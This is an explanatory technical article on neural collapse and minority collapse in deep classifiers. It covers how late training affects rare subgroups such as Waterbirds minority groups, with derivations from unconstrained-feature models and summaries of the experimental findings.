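# Neural collapse, minority collapse and the loss of subgroup structure in late training

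## What are neural collapse, spurious attributes and minority groups?

Neural collapse is a pattern that emerges in the last layer of a neural network classifier when training continues after the network classifies every training example correctly. The vectors that the network computes for examples of the same class converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes move to equal distances from one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It is unrelated to "model collapse", which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as a failure of generative models trained on their own output.

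A different body of research studies classifiers that do well on average but badly on rare kinds of example, such as a waterbird standing in a forest. Usually the model has come to rely on something that correlates with the label in the training data, here the water behind the bird. Neural collapse might help explain these errors. If late training maps all waterbirds to one point, it may also erase whatever distinguished the forest waterbirds, and this may be why the model confidently classifies new pictures of them as landbirds. Whether this is right depends on several separate claims, which require terms from both fields to state precisely.

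### The last layer and the terminal phase

In a classifier with K labels, the layers before the final one turn an input x into a vector h, called the last-layer features. The final layer is a linear classifier with a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each label k. It computes the score w_k·h + b_k for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the probability of the predicted label is the model's confidence. The class mean μ_k is the average of h over all training examples with label k. The global mean μ_G is the average of the class means.

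Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss stays above zero even when the model classifies every example correctly. An example with p = 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, and raising p to 0.99 reduces it to 0.010. The loss can therefore keep falling after the training error reaches zero and stays there. Papyan, Han and Donoho call this stage the terminal phase of training.

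### The four regularities

Papyan and colleagues describe neural collapse as four regularities that the network approaches during this phase.

- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class shrink to their class mean, so that h → μ_k for every training example with label k.
- NC2, equal angles: measured from the global mean, the class means reach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with cosine −1/(K − 1). No wider angle is possible for K vectors that all keep the same angle from one another. The arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. Two means point in opposite directions, three stand 120 degrees apart, and ten stand about 96 degrees apart.
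- NC3, alignment of the classifier: each weight vector comes to point along its own class mean. In symbols, w_k/‖W‖ → (μ_k − μ_G)/‖M‖, where the matrix W stacks the weight vectors and M stacks the centred class means.
- NC4, the nearest-mean rule: the predicted label becomes the label of the closest class mean, so that the k with the largest w_k·h + b_k is also the k with the smallest ‖h − μ_k‖.

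NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3 with a little algebra. The squared distance from h to a class mean expands to

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G)·(μ_k − μ_G) + ‖μ_k − μ_G‖².

The first term is the same for every label, and under NC2 so is the last. The closest mean is therefore the one with the largest product in the middle term. Under NC3, that product is the classifier's score, up to scale and given matching biases. The argument holds for any h, including one from a test image, so a test image whose features are closer to the wrong mean gets the wrong label, no matter how tightly the training features have collapsed.

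Formal statements of the four properties, such as the one in *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss*, typically assume that every label has the same number of training examples. Theorists have proved that, under this assumption, collapse minimizes the training loss in a simplified model. When some labels are much rarer than others, the theory instead predicts minority collapse, in which the classifier vectors of the rare labels merge.

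### Measuring NC1

The usual measure of variability collapse, which also goes by the name NC1, compares the spread inside classes with the spread between them:

NC1 = (1/K) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) defines each part of the measure Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/K. Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_k)(h − μ_k)ᵀ over the examples of each label and then over labels. Σ_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μ_k − μ_G)(μ_k − μ_G)ᵀ over labels. The dagger marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B in the directions where the class means differ and is zero in all other directions. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal entries of the product. This gives a sum of ratios of within-class to between-class variance, one for each of the at most K − 1 directions in which the class means differ. Dividing by K brings the sum close to an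 average ratio.

In a small example with two labels and two-dimensional features, label A has four training examples at (4, 3), (4, −3), (6, 3) and (6, −3), and label B has their mirror images at (−4, ±3) and (−6, ±3). The class means are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and the global mean is the origin. The variance within each class is 1 along the first coordinate and 9 along the second. The variance between the class means is 25 along the first coordinate and 0 along the second, so NC1 = ½ × 1/25 = 0.02. If further training moves the first coordinates to ±4.9 and ±5.1, the within-class variance along that axis drops to 0.01 and NC1 drops to 0.0002. Multiplying all features by ten would change neither value of NC1, which is useful because features can grow in length during training.

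The calculation leaves out the variance of 9 along the second coordinate because, with two labels, the class means differ in exactly one direction and the measure ignores spread in every other. A two-label model can therefore score close to zero while its classes remain spread out in directions that might encode, say, the background of a photograph. Most image benchmarks for spurious attributes have two labels, so this limitation applies to them.

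### How far real networks collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho trained 480 models, using three standard architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image datasets, from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the photographs of ImageNet. All four regularities strengthened through the terminal phase across these settings. The networks' decisions also moved towards the nearest-mean rule on test images. They also reported that training beyond zero error improved test accuracy and robustness, so they saw collapse as a good sign.

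The trend was general, but the end point varied widely between datasets. In *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read the ratio of within-class to between-class variation from the 2020 curves. It was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet, which means that the spread inside ImageNet classes was still larger, on average, than the spread between them. They also report the typical distance of a feature vector from its class mean, as a fraction of that mean's length. This was 0.00075 in their own MNIST run and 0.3285 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure comes from earlier work by Cui and colleagues.

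Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of the task. Another part comes from ordinary training practice. Many practitioners stop training when validation accuracy stops improving, well before collapse could finish. They also crop and flip the training images at random, which adds variation within each class. The 2020 experiments used neither early stopping nor random cropping and flipping.

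Some researchers doubt the idea more broadly. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues, citing earlier measurements, that the features of real networks do not collapse to one point per class. This fits the ImageNet numbers if the claim is only that collapse is incomplete on hard datasets, but it is harder to reconcile with the MNIST results. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) offers a more workable view, that collapse happens by degrees, starting before the terminal phase and increasing during it. The extent of collapse should therefore be measured for each dataset rather than assumed from the 2020 result.

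### Spurious attributes, groups and Waterbirds

A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of existing photographs, labelled each as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

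A group consists of all examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) lists their sizes as follows.

| Label | Background | Training images | Test images | Place in its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,225 | Majority group |
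| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,225 | Minority group |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 | Majority group |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 | Minority group |

A minority group is a rare group of examples within a class that have a spurious attribute usually associated with another label. Some papers call these bias-conflicting examples. Sagawa and colleagues gave each kind of bird both backgrounds equally often in the test set, because the rare combinations would otherwise have too few images to estimate accuracy.

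Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It chooses the network weights that minimise the average loss over all training examples. A classifier can do well on average and still fail on small groups. One that looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) but wrong on every image in both minority groups. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is zero for the background-only classifier.

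Real networks do better than that, but by less than their average accuracy suggests. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, an image network, on Waterbirds with ERM for 300 epochs (passes through the training data). Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average, weighting the groups by their share of the training set, and 60.0% on the worst group. Its training accuracy was 100% in every group, including the group of 56 waterbirds on land. The poor worst-group accuracy is therefore a failure to generalise, since the network fitted the rare training images but still misclassified new images of the same kind.

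In the same experiments, when Sagawa and colleagues stopped ERM after a single epoch, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 6.7% on the test set and 7.1% on the training set. Longer training helped the minority a great deal, which fits poorly with any account in which late training does the damage. However, the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy peaked between the first epoch and the last, so it doesn't rule out some harm from the terminal phase itself.

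CelebA, the other common image benchmark, contains photographs of celebrity faces. The label is hair colour (blond or not), and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, and the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group.

### A minority group is not a minority class

A minority class is a label with few training examples. Minority classes and minority groups overlap often enough to be confused. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds are a minority class, with 1,113 of the 4,795 images, yet most of them belong to the majority group of that class. The 184 landbirds on water are a minority group inside the larger class. MultiNLI, a benchmark in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, has a minority group but no minority class. Its three labels are equally common, but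 only 1,521 of its 206,175 training pairs combine the label "entailment" with a negation word, because negation in this dataset usually goes with contradiction.

The difference matters for theory because the network's loss depends only on class labels. A minority class has its own classifier vector, which can merge with those of other minority classes, whereas a minority group shares the vector of its class. Applying a theorem about minority classes to minority groups therefore requires further argument. Hill and colleagues observe that most of the work on collapse under imbalance concerns minority classes.

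### Four claims

Hill and colleagues first hypothesized a link between neural collapse and errors on minority groups. Under this hypothesis, all features collapse during training to class means dominated by the majority groups, which biases the classifier. The classifier then misclassifies unseen minority examples, whose features have not collapsed. The hypothesis is a natural one, but their experiments did not support it, and it combines claims that can be true or false separately.

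1. The training features of subgroups merge. Waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water become indistinguishable in the last layer. A low NC1 for the whole class is weak evidence for this, since the minority hardly affects it. Suppose that all landbirds sit at one point, all waterbirds on water at another, and the 56 waterbirds on land exactly halfway between. NC1 is then about 0.013, lower than in the two-label example above, with the minority nowhere near its class mean. Testing the claim takes measurements group by group.

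2. They merge at the right class mean. Waterbirds on land could in principle merge with the landbirds that share their background. Perfect training accuracy tells against that, because it puts every training image on the correct side of the decision boundary, though an image can be on the correct side and still far from its mean.

3. Minority test features fall near the wrong class mean. This concerns images that the network has never processed, and collapse in training does not settle it. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), found that collapse on the training set failed to carry over to the test set. In an interview for AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), researchers from the original line of work reported that it does appear on test data, "at a much slower rate".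 On either finding, test features stay more spread out than training features, and a wrong prediction shows only that a test image is closer to the wrong mean than to the right one. It may be far from both.

4. The errors are confident. Suppose that two class means sit at +5 and −5 on a line and that the difference between the two scores is twice the position on that line. A waterbird whose features land right on the landbird mean then gets the label "landbird" with probability 0.99995. One that strays only half a unit past the midpoint gets the same wrong label with probability 0.73. Worst-group accuracy counts these two errors alike, so a low figure is no evidence that the errors are confident.

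## Why does training pull every example of a class to one point, whatever its subgroup?

The first two claims are that subgroups' training features merge, and that they merge at the mean of their own class. In theory, both should happen because the training loss depends on each image's scores and label, and the label does not include the background. Theorists make this argument precise in a few lines using a simplified model, but it is harder to say how much of it carries over to a real network.

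### The unconstrained feature model

In a real network, the last-layer features are a complicated function of the image and of millions of weights. The unconstrained feature model ignores this function and treats the feature vector h_i of each training example as a free variable, optimised together with the final classifier. The usual justification is that a large enough network can produce almost any set of features for its training images.

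Hong and Ling (2023), in *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data*, study the problem of minimising

L = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ(Wh_i + b, y_i) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2) Σ_i ‖h_i‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖².

N is the number of training examples, y_i is the label of example i, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The other three terms are norm penalties with positive strengths λ_W, λ_H and λ_b. They stand in for weight decay, which penalises large weights. Without them the loss would have no minimum, because scaling up the features and classifier of a perfectly accurate model always lowers the cross-entropy.

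*Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) uses a closely related model that keeps only the network's top layer and caps the average squared length of the features and classifier vectors instead of penalising it.

### Same label, same problem

Suppose that the classifier (W, b) is fixed. The objective then splits into separate problems, one for each example, because no term contains the features of two examples at once. After multiplying by N, the problem for an example with label k is to minimise

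g_k(h) = ℓ(Wh + b, k) + (Nλ_H/2)‖h‖².

The cross-entropy part equals log Σ_j exp(w_j·h + b_j) − (w_k·h + b_k). The first term is convex in h and the second is linear, so the difference is convex. Adding the squared length, which is strictly convex, makes g_k strictly convex, so it has at most one minimiser. A minimiser exists because the penalty grows without limit in every direction. The label is the only property of an example that enters g_k, so all examples with label k get the same feature vector.

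The argument also covers the full problem, in which the classifier is free. If two waterbirds had different vectors h and h′ at the optimum, moving both to the midpoint would not raise their combined cross-entropy and would lower the penalty by λ_H‖h − h′‖²/4, so the original vectors could not have been optimal. Hong and Ling prove within-class collapse in this model for any class sizes, and Fang and colleagues derive it for the layer-peeled model under mild conditions. Unequal class sizes change the angles between the class means, but each class still shrinks to a point.

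Setting the derivative of g_k to zero gives the location of that point:

h = (1/(Nλ_H)) Σ_j (1[j = k] − p_j) w_j,

where p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to label j, and 1[j = k] is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels A and B, the solution for A lies along w_A − w_B, at a distance that balances the cross-entropy against the penalty. If w_A − w_B has length 1, the biases are equal and Nλ_H = 0.1, the distance is 1.63 and the model gives label A a probability of 0.84. This is the answer for every example of A.

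The spurious attribute does not appear in L. The model therefore predicts that waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water merge at the waterbird mean, whether the minority group has 56 members or 5. L uses the labels in the training file, so a mislabelled bird would also merge with the wrong class. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is known to contain some mislabelled birds.

In one trivial exception, the penalties are so strong that all features shrink to zero, and the groups merge along with everything else. For balanced classes, Hong and Ling show that this happens once √(λ_Wλ_H) reaches 1/√(NK), which is 0.01 for two labels and 5,000 images. Below that threshold, their formula also gives the probability that the model assigns to each training image's correct label, which is 0.95 when √(λ_Wλ_H) is 0.001 and 0.995 when it is 0.0001. This probability is the same for majority and minority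 examples. The model can't assign a probability to a test image because it has no way to compute features for images outside the training set.

### What changes when groups carry different weights

Some training methods multiply the loss of each example by a weight. If the weight depends only on the class, as in the class-balanced loss that Hill and colleagues use, every waterbird still faces the same problem and the argument goes through unchanged. Weights that depend on the group break it. The problem for an example with label k in group g becomes

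α_g ℓ(Wh + b, k) + (Nλ_H/2)‖h‖²,

where α_g is the weight of the group. Two groups of the same class now have different problems, and their solutions differ as well. If they shared a feature vector, they would also share the probabilities p_j, and the condition for a minimum would then require α_g Σ_j (1[j = k] − p_j) w_j to have the same value for both groups. With different weights this is possible only if the features are zero.

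This is a deduction from the model, not an experimental finding, and weighting separates the groups less, in relative terms, when the penalty is weaker. In the two-label example, a weight of 5 moves a group from 1.63 to 2.82, which is 73% further from the decision boundary. With a penalty 100,000 times weaker, the same weight moves it from 11.38 to 12.87, which is only 13% further. The classifier is held fixed in both cases. With two labels, the groups' features also differ only in length, because they still lie along w_A − w_B.

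Weighting separates the groups because it multiplies the loss but not the penalty. Copying each minority example five times, with a separate free vector and penalty for each copy, would not separate them at all. In a real network the copies share one feature vector, so the free-vector model does not reliably show how weighting and copying differ.

### The class mean when collapse is incomplete

At full collapse the groups coincide with the class mean, and their sizes do not matter. Before that point they matter a great deal. Write m_water and m_land for the average features of waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. With 1,057 and 56 training images respectively, the waterbird class mean is

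μ = (1,057 m_water + 56 m_land)/1,113 = m_water + 0.05 (m_land − m_water).

The class mean lies about 5% of the way from the majority group's mean to the minority group's mean. A waterbird on land can therefore be far from the class mean even though the typical waterbird is very close to it.

Suppose that waterbirds on water sit at +5 on a line, waterbirds on land at +1, landbirds on land at −5 and landbirds on water at −1. If 95% of each class is on its usual background, the class means are +4.8 and −4.8. The waterbirds on land are 3.8 from their own class mean and 5.8 from the landbird mean, so the nearest-mean rule still classifies them correctly and training accuracy is 100%. However, a new image of a waterbird on land gets the wrong label if its features shift by slightly more than 1 towards the landbirds, whereas a majority image can shift by almost 5 and still be classified correctly.

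Hill and colleagues hypothesize that majority groups dominate the class means. This is arithmetically correct, but it affects training features only while the groups are still apart. In this example, the minority is at risk because its training features have collapsed too little. The unconstrained feature model predicts that the gap between the groups eventually closes.

### What the model leaves out

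The model has no images, no architecture and no limit on training time. To remove the first two, Fang and colleagues start from the set of features that a network can produce with weights of bounded size, and replace it with the set of all features whose average squared length is bounded. They describe this derivation as heuristic. The full pattern of neural collapse does not emerge in their model if the bound uses any norm other than the ordinary Euclidean one.

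Hong and Ling checked the model against real networks by training three image networks for 1,000 epochs on versions of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes. The logarithm of NC1 fell to around −10 in all but one network-dataset combination, where it reached about −6. This supports within-class collapse, although they had added a penalty on the last-layer features, absent from ordinary training, to match the theory. The average scores matched the predictions less closely, differing by about 4% in one experiment and 10% in another with more unequal classes.

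For subgroups, the model's most important omission is the weights a network needs to map images to features. The model's penalty for placing two waterbirds at the same point is the same whatever the pictures look like. A real network has to map different pixels to that point, and weight decay penalises the weights it uses. If the background makes two groups of images very different, merging them might need larger weights than leaving them slightly apart. The spurious attribute could then affect the optimum even though it is absent from the loss. Two results from 2025 bear on whether it does.

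### Deep residual networks and transformers

In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove that the sum of squared weights needed to move features can tend to zero as the network gets deeper. A residual network consists of blocks that each add a small change to their input. Suppose a one-dimensional network has to multiply its input by e^a. With L blocks, each can multiply by about 1 + a/L, using a weight of a/L. The sum of the squared weights is then L × (a/L)² = a²/L, which tends to zero as L grows. The proof extends this to whole datasets by assigning each training example a series of blocks that moves it to its target along a smooth path.

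In the limit, then, mapping a waterbird on land to the same point as a waterbird on water does not raise the training objective. By the theorem, every global optimum of the regularised training problem is approximately collapsed, and the distance from full collapse shrinks roughly as 1/√L. NC1 here is the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. Unlike the usual measure, this ratio counts spread in every direction, including any that encodes the background.

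The conditions are as follows.

- The classes are balanced. The theorem assumes nothing about the sizes of groups inside a class.
- The training images are all distinct. For transformers, identical contexts must carry the same label.
- The network uses LayerNorm, an operation that centres and rescales each feature vector.
- The loss is cross-entropy or mean squared error, with weight decay on all layers except the input embedding. Biases are exempt.
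- Each residual block (in a transformer, the feed-forward part of each block) has one linear layer and the penalty stays constant as depth grows, or it has two linear layers and the penalty on all layers except the last shrinks towards zero.

The last condition is the most restrictive. With two linear layers per block, each layer needs a weight of about √(a/L), so the sum of the squared weights no longer goes to zero as depth grows. Súkeník and colleagues give a dataset on which such networks do not approach collapse under a constant penalty, and leave the general case open.

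ResNet-50, the usual network for Waterbirds, doesn't meet these conditions. Each block has three convolutional layers, the network uses batch normalisation, and the Waterbirds classes differ in size. ResNet-50 also has only 16 blocks, while the construction in the proof would need thousands for a training set of 4,795 images. The theorem is therefore evidence that architecture and input need not prevent collapse, but weaker evidence that any particular benchmark model has collapsed.

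Depth appears to help well before the limit. Súkeník and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, and the collapse measures improved with depth. They trained for 5,000 epochs, while Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 on Waterbirds.

### Small loss and small gradient

Assuming that a trained network has reached a global optimum is demanding, since nobody can check it. In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) instead use two quantities that can be measured during training, the remaining loss and the size of the gradient. They study a three-layer network with squared loss and balanced classes. Its first layer is infinitely wide and its last layer is linear, a setting known as the mean-field regime.

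The argument has two parts. When the gradient is small, weight decay has removed almost all of the feature vector that the final classifier cannot use. When the loss is small, the part that the classifier does use has to produce almost exactly the target for the label. Together these determine the feature vector up to a small error, and the target depends only on the label. If the gradient with respect to the feature-learning layers is exactly zero, the bound simplifies to

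(1/n) Σ_i ‖h_i − t(y_i)‖² ≤ 2L/(γ²σ²),

where n is the number of training examples, t(y) is the common point for label y, L is the remaining squared loss without penalties, γ is a fixed scaling factor in the network and σ is the smallest singular value of the final weight matrix. A gradient that is small but not zero adds a term proportional to its square. Wu and Mondelli also prove that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, brings both quantities down far enough for NC1 to fall below any chosen level, provided that the regularisation is weak enough and training is long enough.

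Their experiments happen to use classes with obvious subgroups. In one, they merged the ten MNIST digits into three labels by remainder after division by three, so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 shared a label. In another, the labels were three broad categories of CIFAR-100 (aquatic mammals, large carnivores and people), each made up of five original classes. NC1 fell to a low level in both. The subgroups were similar in size, so if one had stayed far from the rest of its class along the directions separating the labels, NC1 would have been noticeably higher. This is decent evidence that training can merge images that share a label even when they look quite different.

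The bound is weaker evidence about rare groups because it limits only the average squared deviation over the whole training set. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set. If they accounted for all of the remaining deviation, their average squared deviation would be about 86 times that of the whole set. A loss and gradient small enough to guarantee that the typical example has collapsed may therefore guarantee very little about the minority.

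### Why optimal does not mean reached

Training could fail to reach the collapsed optimum by getting stuck or by running out of time. Getting stuck is unlikely in the unconstrained feature model. Hong and Ling show that, when there are more feature dimensions than labels, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other stationary point is a saddle, where the loss decreases in some direction. By the same-label argument, subgroups are merged even at the saddles, because the gradient vanishes only if each h_i minimises its own strictly convex problem. But Hong and Ling caution that the loss landscape of a real network is inherently different.

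Time is the more serious constraint. Under gradient flow in the penalised model, the features of two examples with the same label always descend the same strictly convex function, even as the classifier changes that function. The distance between them at time t is therefore at most e^(−λ_H t) times the initial distance. Subgroups approach each other steadily, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. With λ_H = 10⁻⁶, the value Hong and Ling used in their first experiments, halving the distance could take about 690,000 units of time, or 6.9 million gradient steps of size 0.1.

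The cross-entropy term speeds this up, but only in directions where the classifier vectors differ, and its effect fades as the model becomes confident. In all other directions, only the penalty shrinks the difference between the groups. If the model encodes the background in those directions, the difference could persist long after the training error reaches zero.

*Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses the same model without penalties. It proves that gradient flow converges to neural collapse from a special family of starting points when the classes are balanced and their number is a power of two. Convergence slows exponentially as the scores grow, and from an unfavourable start the model can stay near a saddle for arbitrarily long. With eight or more labels, a standard measure of distance from collapse can even increase for a while. These last two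 effects concern the angles between classes, since the special starting points already place all examples of a label together. Small random starting values tend to avoid them, and they do not arise with two labels. The exponential slowdown is what matters for a benchmark such as Waterbirds, because a model can be accurate and confident on its training set, and barely changing, while still some distance from the limit the theory describes.

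## What is minority collapse, and does it apply to subgroups inside a class?

In the unconstrained feature model, each class shrinks to a point whatever its size, but class sizes affect where the points lie. Minority collapse occurs when several classes are so small that their points coincide, and so do their classifier vectors. The theory is about rare labels, so it doesn't explain how training might erase a subgroup inside a class, such as waterbirds on land, which has no label of its own.

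### The imbalance ratio

Fang and colleagues found minority collapse in the layer-peeled model before they looked for it in real networks. They divide the K classes into K_A large ones with n_A training examples each and K_B small ones with n_B each, and call R = n_A/n_B the imbalance ratio. At R = 1 the classes are balanced and any two classifier vectors have cosine −1/(K − 1). As R grows, the vectors of the small classes turn towards one another. At a finite ratio R₀ their average cosine reaches 1 and their lengths are about equal, so they are effectively one vector. Above R₀, the model gives all the small classes the same probability for any given image. It may still separate small classes from large ones, but it cannot tell the small ones apart.

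Minority collapse happens because the model caps the average squared length of the features and classifier vectors. Separating two classes uses up some of that length. The large classes contribute most of the average loss, so the optimal solution uses the length mainly to separate them. Tighter caps lower R₀.

The finite threshold comes from solving the model numerically. Fang and colleagues proved only that the differences between the small classes' vectors tend to zero as R tends to infinity. They left open whether the vectors become exactly equal at a finite R.

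Fang and colleagues then tested the prediction on VGG13 with subsets of CIFAR-10. Seven classes kept all 5,000 training images and the other three kept fewer, depending on R. With weight decay of either 5 × 10⁻³ or 5 × 10⁻⁴, the average cosine among the three small classes rose to 1 at close to the predicted ratio, and the stronger weight decay lowered the ratio at which this happened. However, the prediction was not made entirely in advance, because they set the model's caps to match the trained networks.

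ResNet-18 collapsed only at much higher imbalance ratios. With seven large classes, its average cosine reached 1 at R = 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which leaves one training image per small class, and at R = 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, which leaves two.

Small-class test accuracy was already poor at imbalance ratios (R) too low for the classifier vectors to merge. On Fashion-MNIST with seven large classes and R = 1,000, which leaves six images per small class, ResNet-18 classified only 5.53% of small-class test images correctly. Minority collapse can't fully explain this result, because the network's classifier vectors had not yet merged, and a network that recognised the three small classes as a set and guessed among them would get about 33%. Fang and colleagues attribute accuracies this low to networks assigning small-class images to large classes. A network can therefore give rare test examples common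 labels even when its classifier vectors haven't merged.

Minority collapse also rules out zero training error, because a model that gives several labels equal probability cannot classify all their training images correctly. Fang and colleagues point out that it therefore departs from the terminal phase of training, though only slightly, because few images are affected.

### Where the threshold comes from

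Hong and Ling found the exact thresholds for the version of the model that penalises length instead of capping it, assuming at least two large and two small classes. Let N = K_A n_A + K_B n_B be the number of training examples and λ_Z = √(λ_Wλ_H) the geometric mean of the penalty strengths on the classifier and the features. The optimum depends on λ_Z as follows.

- Up to √n_B/N, the small classes remain distinct.
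- Between √n_B/N and √n_A/N, all small classes share one feature vector and one classifier vector.
- Above √n_A/N, every feature vector and classifier vector is zero, so the model no longer distinguishes any classes. This is complete collapse.

A short calculation explains the first threshold. Suppose small classes 1 and 2 share one classifier vector and one feature vector, so the model gives labels 1 and 2 the same probability. We choose a direction at right angles to every vector in the model, then move w_1 a small distance a along it and w_2 the same distance the opposite way. We also move the features of class 1 a distance c along it and those of class 2 the same distance the opposite way. For an example of class 1, the score for label 1 rises by ac and the score for label 2 falls by ac, which lowers its loss by (1 − p_1 + p_2)ac = ac to leading order. The same holds for class 2 with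 the labels swapped, and no other example's scores change, so the average loss falls by 2n_B ac/N.

Meanwhile the penalties rise by λ_W a² + λ_H n_B c². For a given product ac, the cheapest combination of a and c makes this 2λ_Z√n_B ac. Separating the classes lowers the objective only if

2n_B/N > 2λ_Z√n_B, which means λ_Z < √n_B/N.

This calculation considers only small movements away from a merged solution, whereas Hong and Ling prove the result for the global optimum.

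To test the thresholds, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 subsets for 2,000 epochs, with n_A = 500 and n_B = 100. They penalised the last-layer features and classifier directly and turned off ordinary weight decay, so that λ_Z had the same meaning as in the theory. With five large and five small classes, N is 3,000. The small classes should merge at √100/3,000 = 0.0033, and everything should collapse at √500/3,000 = 0.0075. (The published text misplaces the decimal point in the second figure.)

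| Large and small classes | N | Minority collapse: predicted | Observed | Complete collapse: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 3,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0075 | 0.0069 or lower |
| 3 and 7 | 2,200 | 0.0045 | About 0.0045 | 0.0102 | Between 0.0086 and 0.0094 |

The first threshold matches the prediction to within the spacing of the penalties tested, but complete collapse occurs at a weaker penalty than predicted. The theory also allows an intermediate stage, just before complete collapse, in which the small classes' vectors are zero and the large classes are still distinct. The experiments showed no strong sign of this stage.

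Hong and Ling also express the threshold as an imbalance ratio. For fixed λ_Z and n_B, the small classes merge once

R ≥ (1/K_A)(1/(λ_Z√n_B) − K_B).

With λ_Z = 0.005, n_B = 100 and five classes of each kind, this gives R = 3, or 300 images per large class, and the experimental result matched. Adding images of other classes can therefore make the small classes merge, even though their own data hasn't changed, because each small-class image then makes up a smaller share of the average loss.

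These penalties are unusually strong. In their other experiments, Hong and Ling used λ_W = 10⁻³ and λ_H = 10⁻⁶, which makes λ_Z about 0.00003. With that value and the same small classes, R would have to reach about 630. Minority collapse did not appear when they trained networks without weight decay. They also prove that if the classes grow in proportion and Nλ_Z stays fixed below √n_B, the arrangement slowly approaches the balanced one. The imbalance ratio alone therefore does not determine whether small classes merge.

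### Angles and lengths under weak penalties

Since ordinary penalties are weaker, it matters how imbalanced classes are arranged when no merger takes place. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, answer this for the limit in which the penalty tends to zero. In that limit the lengths of the vectors grow without bound, but their relative arrangement converges to the solution of a simpler problem, which is to minimise

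½‖W‖² + ½‖H‖², subject to (w_y − w_c)·h ≥ 1

for every training example, where H collects the feature vectors, y is the example's label and c is any other label. At the optimum, every example scores 1 − 1/K for its own label and −1/K for each of the others, whatever the class sizes. Thrampoulidis and colleagues call the resulting arrangement SELI, short for simplex-encoded-labels interpolation.

Although the scores do not depend on class size, the angles and lengths do. Suppose that half of the classes are large and half are small, and write s = √((R + 1)/2). The cosine between the classifier vectors of two small classes is then

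(−2 + s)/(K − 2 + s).

It equals −1/(K − 1) for balanced classes and tends to 1 as R grows, so minority collapse is a limiting case. The theorem also determines the features. The cosine between the feature vectors of two small classes is the same expression with 1/s in place of s, so it moves in the opposite direction as R grows. With four classes, the angles are as follows.

| R | Between the classifier vectors of the two small classes | Between their feature vectors |
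|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109° | 109° |
| 10 | 85° | 130° |
| 100 | 56° | 150° |

As the classifier vectors approach one another, the features move apart. Each score is the product of a classifier vector and a feature vector, so the features have to separate for the scores to stay the same. Nearly parallel classifier vectors are therefore not evidence that features have merged. The lengths of the vectors also change. At R = 100, classifier vectors are 1.7 times as long for the large classes as for the small ones, while feature vectors are 2.5 times as long for the small classes as for the large ones.

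Even the classifier vectors converge very slowly. With four classes, the cosine between the small classes' vectors reaches 0.99 only at an imbalance ratio of about 317,000. Thrampoulidis and colleagues also show that, when the loss is summed over examples instead of averaged, minority collapse does not occur at any finite ratio if the penalty is below ½. This is consistent with Hong and Ling, whose threshold in the same scaling is √n_B, which is at least 1.

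They tested SELI by training ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at imbalance ratios up to 100. The networks ended up closer to SELI than to the simplex ETF, but the fit worsened with imbalance and was worse for features than for classifiers. The predicted angles between features at R = 100 are therefore the least certain of these predictions.

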